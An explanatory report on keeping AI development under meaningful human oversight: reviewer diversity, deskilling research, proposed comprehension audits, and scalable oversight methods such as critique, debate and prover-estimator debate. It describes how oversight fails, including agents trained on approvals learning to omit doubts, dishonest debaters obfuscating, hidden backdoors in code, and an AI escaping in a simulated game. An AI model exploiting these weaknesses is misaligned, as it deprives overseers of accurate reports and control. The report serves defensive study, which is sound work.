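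The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other software. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some supporters of the method of misdescribing the experiment. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The issue has become topical again because AI makes extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many AI-written versions of the same program.

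A programmer who would forget a case when writing code probably won't notice that somebody else has forgotten it. The choice of reviewers therefore matters more than their number. In the example with the invisible defects, a fifth reviewer like the first four would raise the share found by less than one percentage point. A fifth reviewer with different training, who could see 30 per cent of the defects the others couldn't, would raise it from 49 to about 64 per cent.

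### A proof too long for one reader

The largest test of collective checking may be the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in pure mathematics. A group describes a kind of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group is built from "simple" groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

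The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker write in *Big mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians had in principle checked each article, but that the proof as a whole was difficult or impossible to understand.

The articles fit together because they followed a plan that Daniel Gorenstein proposed in 1972. Mathematicians would imagine the smallest simple group missing from the list, sort the possibilities into cases, and show in every case that no such group could exist. Gorenstein explained which cases existing articles covered, which were still open, and where he expected trouble. Mathematicians could then pick a case and work on it without mastering the rest, while Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress.

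For more than twenty years, mathematicians treated the classification of finite simple groups as proved while a large piece of the proof was missing. Group theorists agreed around 1980 that the proof was finished, but one of the major cases, the "quasithin" groups, rested on incomplete, unpublished work. The gap was hard to fill, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't publish a full treatment until 2004.

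On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, says the agents followed the original proof, so the project also tested how well people had checked that proof.

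Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions that authors had forgotten to state. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

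Specialists had relied on a faulty argument for forty years and still reached the right conclusion. Collectively, they judged the result better than they checked the individual steps. That may be partly because they had other reasons to believe it, since they had searched hard for new simple groups, and finding one missing from the list would have been a major discovery. But this is a single case, and the theorem is famous partly because it held up, so we can't infer from it how often experts are right about something that none of them can survey as a whole.

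### Less time and no theorem

AI developers can't count on having decades to find their mistakes. A gap in a proof about finite groups does little harm before someone fills it, but a flaw in training code can end up in a model that millions of people use and that helps to build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues note that fixing such a flaw may require retraining the model, and that developers may not be able to detect it in the finished model.

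The group theorists also knew exactly what they had to prove. The statement fits in a sentence and didn't depend on anyone's opinion, although the list of exceptions grew as they discovered more of them. Gorenstein's plan had to cover every possible group, so people could identify the quasithin case as missing. A company that wants its next model to be honest and useful has no such statement to prove. It can list the failures it has thought of, but no argument shows that the list is complete, so a team can check everything on it and still miss an important failure.

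Mathematicians also published their articles, so anyone with the training could look for errors. AI companies keep most details of their designs from competitors, so only employees and outsiders the company lets in can review them. These reviewers know that another company may release its model first.

AI developers have the big advantage of being able to run what they have built. The group theorists mostly had to find mistakes by reading, but a test can reveal a mistake that every reviewer missed. This helps only with failures that show up in tests.

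### Relying on somebody else

People in a group often do less than they would alone because each expects the others to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In code review, it can cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would find 60 per cent of the defects. If four reviewers each find only 20 per cent because they count on the others, then together they find 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, even if they have no blind spots in common.

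One developer at Microsoft asked two colleagues to review a change and added the team's mailing list as an optional reviewer to keep everyone informed. That was reasonable, but the mailing list shouldn't be counted as additional scrutiny, because nobody on it had a duty to read the code.

Fagan's procedure makes it harder for responsibility to diffuse by giving every member a role and making the moderator answerable for each fix. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and were less likely to rely on automation uncritically. But accountability alone isn't enough. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), overseers need clear duties, enough time and intentions that fit the job, as well as knowledge and the power to intervene.

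Reviewers may also defer to the author, who usually knows the work best. In a walk-through, the author runs the meeting and can steer it away from weak spots in the work, perhaps without meaning to. Fagan had an outsider run the meeting instead. He also insisted that managers never use inspection results to judge programmers' performance, since programmers who expected to suffer for their errors would have little reason to help find them.

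An AI agent won't take offence at criticism, so reviewers have one less reason to be polite. But it can answer every question about its code immediately and fluently, and a reviewer who knows less about the code may find it hard to keep objecting. A company could borrow from Fagan and ask the engineer responsible to explain the agent's change to the reviewers without the agent's help. If the engineer couldn't explain it, the reviewers would at least know that they were relying on the agent's account.

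Deadlines make all of this worse. Fagan warned that teams under immediate pressure would neglect inspections unless managers scheduled them like any other work. He thought this was false economy, because an error could cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on. But skipping an inspection saves time now, while the extra repairs come later and may fall to another team. When a competitor is about to release a model, the immediate saving will probably weigh more. Such pressure may also partly explain why reviewers of open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line.

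A team can also lose the few people who know how the parts fit together. Remmert and Waldecker argue that a proof as large as the classification needs at least one person with the whole picture in mind, and they have much evidence that Gorenstein was that person from the 1970s until he died in 1992. Other mathematicians have since tried to record how the parts fit together. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American described in 2015 as the short version. Thomas (2015) reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that a group was partway through rewriting the entire proof.

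They could spend years on this because the theorem wasn't going to change. An AI company that loses its equivalent of Gorenstein has to train a successor while agents keep changing the design. Ordinary code review used to provide some of that training. One manager at Microsoft valued it as a way to groom "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. A team that hands both writing and reviewing code to agents has to find another way to train backup developers.

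## Testing whether the people responsible understand the design

A team's review is limited by how well the reviewers know the work. Many senior engineers at AI companies learned their trade by writing code, so for now the companies can draw on that knowledge, but it may not last. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which novices never become competent. A company that relies on people to check its agents needs a way to find out whether either is happening.

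### The operator who only watches

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes factories and cockpits where machines handled routine control and a person stood by to take over. Designers often considered operators unreliable and automated whatever they could. This left operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which tended to be the hardest.

An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had acquired under manual control,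 and that later generations wouldn't have them.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't keep up with the details and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear how human judgement could be good enough to check the decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them.

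Reviewing code is somewhat easier than operating an automated system, because a reviewer can stop, reread a change and run tests, whereas an operator may have only minutes to act. But the argument about practice also applies to reviewers, and it gets stronger as the technology improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If OpenAI's researchers intervene in fewer of their agents' tasks, they will also get less practice at noticing when they should.

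### Learning a library with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers learn something new with an AI assistant. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an assistant that could write the complete solution on request, and half to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

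Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that ticks while other parts of the program run. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts behind Trio and could read code and find errors, as someone checking an agent's work would need to.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the total. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average participant without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those with it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about one in a hundred such experiments.

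The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by getting stuck and then solving the problem.

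Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions.

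*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports mixed results from later trials. In one trial with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

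So AI help doesn't always stop people from learning. But engineers who hand whole tasks to agents work much like the participants who learned least. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a worse effect than their chat assistant, because agents require even less thought. Their experiment lasted about an hour and involved people who were new to the library, so it provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have.

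### What oversight does to the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), draws on decades of research on automation to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, approve its steps and foresee the consequences, all at once. After enough requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experts are a large part of the concern, since even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

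Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents worse. Developers often train agents on people's approval. Suppose reviewers approve 95 per cent of changes that come with a short, confident summary, but only 80 per cent of those with a frank list of doubts. Training on these decisions would reward agents for leaving out the doubts, even if no developer wanted that. The next reviewer would then have less information and would probably approve even more.

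Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a working system. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from other kinds of work and from people's own accounts. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much skills decline among professional AI researchers.

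The remedies are fairly easy to try. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without AI, and take turns so that nobody reviews for too long. Companies could bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

They could also plant known errors in the agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge advised against making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it, but a little distrust may be healthy in someone reviewing AI-written code. Someone would still have to make sure that any planted error the reviewers missed didn't end up in a real training run.

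### A level below which approval is empty

In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum a person must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully. The threshold depends on the person's role. A software engineer supervising AI, for example, needs to know the program's assumptions and how it can fail, but doesn't need to remember the programming language's exact syntax.

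They list three abilities that an overseer must have, and hold that strength in one can't make up for a lack of another:

- Verification is the ability to find flaws in an answer that sounds right.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning behind a result again, under time pressure and without an AI summary.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or call for help.

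Someone who falls below the threshold can still click "approve", but the approval gives no information about the design. According to Lin and colleagues, a typical sign that software engineers have fallen below it is that their debugging turns into asking the AI to fix the problem again.

They recommend testing people without AI help, because an engineer who reads out an assistant's explanation shows only that the assistant can explain the code. An examiner could ask the engineer to diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. Such tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings.

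Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for what people don't know, and the loss becomes obvious only when something unusual happens. That explains why a company might discover the problem suddenly, but people's understanding could have been declining for years. Nobody has measured the threshold for any job in AI development, and in practice it would be a pass mark that somebody would have to choose.

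### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would turn this principle into a procedure with consequences. The auditors would preferably come from outside the company, but they would need to work inside it for months, with access to its code, plans and training materials. They would also need to know the subject as well as the staff do.

The auditors first choose a contribution, which is a piece of work with a definite purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training method. One contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. Auditors can choose contributions at random, for their importance, or because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers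 nearly stop commenting.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the specifications, code, logs and results, with AI help if they like, and plan their questions. If they find good evidence that the team understands the work, they can drop the audit and write up their reasons, unless they chose the contribution at random. Otherwise they call a meeting at notice too short for anyone to catch up on work they never understood. If the team doesn't meet in time, its work is put on hold until it does.

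The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or come up with answers. They have to say so if an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask how the contribution works, why the team built it that way and how it can fail, then follow up on the answers. No single person needs to know everything, but at least one must be able to answer on each important aspect. The required depth varies by subject:

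| Depth required | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, behaviour of the code, how the work was done | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for important choices |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | Inner workings of the model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally understands |

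The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass means the team showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. A conditional pass means the team has a deadline to fix a gap in its understanding of something less critical. A failure means the team didn't understand something important, or showed a general pattern of poor understanding.

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff or their managers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a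 new one would give the team more time to study.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on. The team leader explains the design well and says the software leaves out any test run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where this happens, but the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could win. Nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

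In the other case, an engineer reran a test after getting a strange result and reported only the second run. The engineer can list the likely causes and explain the decision, but admits that they cannot justify excluding the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding rather than scientific judgement. This distinction gives teams less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means a company could pass its audits while making bad decisions that its staff understand.

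### How many audits are enough

A company can't examine every contribution this way, so the auditors work from a sample. As with random tests of a model, if a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. To make this at least d, the auditors need (1 − f)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − d. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of audits:

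n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up.

To have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors need 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5 per cent would. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also follow warning signs when failures are rare.

The calculation assumes that the auditors choose contributions at random and that one contribution's result doesn't affect the chance that another fails. Auditing only a few teams can break the second assumption. Suppose five of a company's 20 teams understand none of their work and the other 15, which produce just as much, understand all of theirs. Seventeen contributions drawn at random from the whole company would almost certainly expose the problem. But learning how a team works takes time, so the auditors might pick four teams at random and examine only those. They would then have a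 28 per cent chance of picking four teams that understand their work, and extra audits within those teams wouldn't reveal the problem.

The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the chance that 17 audits find one falls from 99 to 90 per cent, and they need 35 audits to bring it back to 99.

If 17 random audits find no failures, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 16 per cent of its contributions would fail. That would rule out a general collapse of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect, but not a serious gap in the one component that matters most. Auditors would therefore have to examine the most important components deliberately.

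### What a pass leaves out

The audits don't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does. A team could give excellent answers about its data, code and experiments and still have trained a model that deceives people, so a pass is only limited evidence about the finished model. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody in the industry can fully explain a model's behaviour, so everyone would fail an audit that required it. They instead require the kind of knowledge that researchers normally had when they did the work themselves. This is sensible, because automation could weaken people's understanding of the parts of a design that they can read.

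The audits could also miss problems that arise when different teams' work is combined. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) says that a group has collective understanding only if its members can find and combine their different knowledge, examine their disagreements, and keep doing so as people come and go. An audit can test for some of this. If an expert leaves, for example, Bodkin and colleagues would typically give those who continue work on an important system two months to understand it. But the engineer behind a data filter and the engineer behind a scoring rule could pass separate audits without realising that the filter and the rule together train a model to guess. To catch that, the auditors would have to treat the whole training method as one contribution and question both engineers about how its parts interact.

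No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with no binding consequences, in which two full-time auditors carry out 22 audits. If a tenth of contributions would fail, that many audits would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the time to set up access. One measure of success would be whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

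Two auditors who agree may both be too easily impressed. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits had missed them. The company could test the audits by including a few teams who had deliberately not read the code they were presenting, without telling the auditors which ones. If those teams passed, the company would know not to rely on the method.

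### Auditors, deadlines and rivals

Few people could do the auditors' job, and AI companies presumably want to hire many of them. At the pilot's pace, a single company would need about eight full-time auditors to complete 90 audits in three months. The organisations that might supply these auditors are new and small. They have few possible clients and mostly depend on those clients' voluntary cooperation, so an auditor who gives an important project a failing grade may not be invited back.

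Bodkin and colleagues propose reducing this conflict of interest by having a separate board supervise the auditors and, ideally, not letting a company choose who audits it. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither company has promised to let those evaluators test what its staff understand.

The staff also have reasons to make an audit go well. Bodkin and colleagues want failures to have no effect on anyone's performance review, and they forbid retaliation. These rules should encourage honesty, much as Fagan's rule about inspection results did at IBM. But a failed audit can still stop a release hundreds of colleagues are waiting for, so engineers would feel some pressure to bluff even if their own jobs were safe.

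Competition adds to the pressure. If a company halts a release while its engineers learn how their own code works, a rival may release first. To avoid that, the company could narrow the questions or grade more leniently. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and published results would make it harder to weaken the test, and that companies have their own reasons not to lose track of what they are building. Companies do have such reasons, but they may set them aside to meet a deadline, as often happened with Fagan's inspections. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest answer would be a legal requirement that applied to every competing company.

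### When the experts can't follow the design

An audit can show that a team never learned how its design works. It is less clear what should happen when the best people available have tried to learn and failed. This report opened with a ten-line training rule that has a forty-page justification. The engineers can recite the rule and show that it does better in tests, but they can't explain why.

The grading criteria for software require staff to explain why it works, so a strict auditor would fail them. A lenient auditor could pass them on the grounds that the rule's success depends on how neural networks learn, which nobody in the industry fully understands. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. Even if they are right, the choice between strict and lenient grading would eventually decide whether the audits limited automation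 at all.

On the strict reading, a company may use only designs that its staff can learn to explain. Bainbridge wrote that if a factory operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even when others would be more efficient. An AI company could likewise tell its agents to propose only training methods that its engineers can master. It would give up some performance that a rival without the rule would keep.

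The lenient reading would still have some value, because auditors could check that engineers know where their understanding stops. An engineer who says "we don't know why this works, so we tried it on three kinds of data and it failed on one" is safer to have in charge than one who has never wondered why it works. Lin and colleagues say that where people can't reach the threshold, a company should reduce the automation, limit what the system can do alone, or hand responsibility to people who do understand. If no such people exist, only the first two options remain.

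The audit rules allow engineers to learn a design from an AI system, as long as they can explain it themselves by the time they approve it. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a way for audits to test AI-assisted oversight, by showing whether the people who use it end up understanding the work. An engineer who had learned the forty-page argument this way might answer every question well. But if the argument contained a subtle error, the engineer would have learned the error too, and the auditors would notice it only if they had some other way to check the argument.

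## Using AI to review AI designs

A second AI system could search the forty-page argument for errors and show the engineer where to look. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, usually with help from AI. These methods rely on the hope that someone who can't assess a whole design can still settle a small dispute about one part of it.

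### Critique

In the simplest method, one model does the work and another writes a critique for a person to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic trained by OpenAI. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. The critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. For example, "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters. A programmer who had never thought of this could confirm it in a minute.

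To train the critic, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so the people rating critiques knew what a good one should mention. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The human critics typically had five years' experience with the programming language and took about fifty minutes per critique. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

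CriticGPT was a research project, but an AI reviewer now reads every pull request at OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. It comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent writes entirely by itself. Authors change their code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on human-written changes.

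The lower figure may mean that the agent's code has fewer real problems, or that the reviewer is worse at finding them. In a separate test on known bugs, giving the reviewer less compute hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code. The agent and the reviewer use the same model, so they may well share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

OpenAI deliberately trained the reviewer to stay quiet about doubtful problems, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

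value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if the reviewer is at least 21 per cent sure. If catching the bug would save ten hours, the threshold drops to about 2.5 per cent. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs would therefore leave out low-confidence warnings that people would want for training code. Teams at OpenAI can adjust the setting, but somebody has to recognise which code needs a different one.

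In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a real improvement, but not enough to offset the growth in code. If code output rises eightfold, people miss the same number of bugs per line, and the reviewer removes a third of those, 5.3 times as many bugs still get through. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since Claude's code could have fewer bugs per line.

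The analysis also covers bugs that are easy to learn from, because engineers notice when a website breaks and can usually trace the cause. But if a model becomes slightly less honest, they may never connect the change to the data filter that caused it. This makes it hard to compile a list of past mistakes for testing a reviewer of training data.

### Debate

A critique helps only if the person reading it can tell whether it is right. In debate, the model that did the work gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues take a pull request as their example:

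1. One AI system writes the pull request. Another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The writer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic picks a single step, which uses a library of existing code, and claims that the library doesn't work that way.
4. The writer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company's servers run a different version.

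A person can now look up the version and decide who is right without reading the rest of the pull request. Developers would train both systems on these decisions, which should teach the writer not to submit code that a critic can show to be flawed.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes for debates that leave the person fully understanding why an answer is correct, so that they don't have to defer much to the model. But the judge in the example has learned little about the pull request beyond a version number. An engineer who approved it on that basis would probably fail a comprehension audit.

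Early experiments mostly had judges answer multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Several studies up to 2024 found that debate or other help from a stronger model could make judges more accurate. But those judges would have understood the story if they had read it, whereas an engineer judging a new training method may read a full description of it and still not understand it.

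### Recursive assistance

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described another approach on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a bigger task into parts and gives them to the model. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. The person can give larger parts to the second model, and the process repeats.

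Suppose a manager has to decide whether a change to training could make the next model less honest. She asks five small questions, such as whether a new data filter removes "I don't know" answers and how the scoring rule treats a missing answer. A model answers them and she draws a conclusion. A second model that has learned from many such sessions can answer questions as large as her original one, so she can then ask it five of those. After four rounds, the five answers she reads rest on 5⁴ = 625 small ones.

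If each small answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the 625 is wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the conclusion still holds when an answer is wrong. Someone also has to think to ask about the filter and the scoring rule together. Ngo's doubt about Drexler's services, that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts, also applies here.

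### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate and recursive assistance both break a large question into small ones, and this can fail even when the honest side knows the right answer. For example, Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors, which Cole found in 1903.

Imagine a debate about the number in 1890. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 12 billion, so the dishonest debater divides those numbers into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows from Lucas's proof that one must be false, but can find out which only by factoring the number. If the honest debater challenges the wrong range, the judge will find no factor there and side with the dishonest debater.

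Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to explain the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano encountered in 2020 when they had people debate physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. To the judge, it looked much like a long argument that was correct, because in both cases one debater insisted there was a mistake somewhere and almost every step the judge checked was correct.

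Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out their whole argument in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. For a pull request, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works, which could take a great deal of space. Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the exchange short by changing the critic's job:

1. The "prover" makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims.
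2. The "estimator" says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination, but doesn't have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of an error and loses if it was wrong.

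In the 1890 debate, the estimator could say that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, but that exactly one range contains one. This implies that the number isn't prime, without locating the factor. If the prover can't find the factor either, suppose it picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. In a one-round version of the game, it gains 0.1 point nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from the false argument.

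Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover, on average, without much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument, a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to undermine it, and ρ is 100. The forty-page argument for the training rule may depend on its steps in this way. The method would then reject it even if every step were correct. That is the safer mistake, but the company would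 have to give up some good designs that are hard to check.

Another problem is that, in the proof, the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added at a given level. Splitting a claim into two or three parts is therefore feasible, but splitting it into twenty is not. Yet the most stable arguments tend to have many separate pieces of evidence.

The guarantees are mathematical, so they aren't evidence of how well real models would play either role. Proofs need checking too. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

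### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be. They had up to 14 language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Someone who is 400 points weaker on that scale wins about one game in eleven:

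1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 = 9 per cent.

They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, and calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
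| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates fall further with larger gaps.

These figures already allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, until the chain reaches the much stronger system. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Smaller steps can be easier, but more of them are needed and every one has to work. If five steps each succeed independently 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

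The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models' ratings spanned only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, and today's models are far more capable than any in the study. The games were also simplified, and the models were following instructions to deceive. The differences between games are more useful. In debate, more capable models made better judges but no more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because more capable models produced more working backdoors, though these were no harder to spot. A company that can choose how to supervise its agents should look for tasks like debate, where extra ability helps the overseer more than the agent being overseen.

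### Agents that work on oversight

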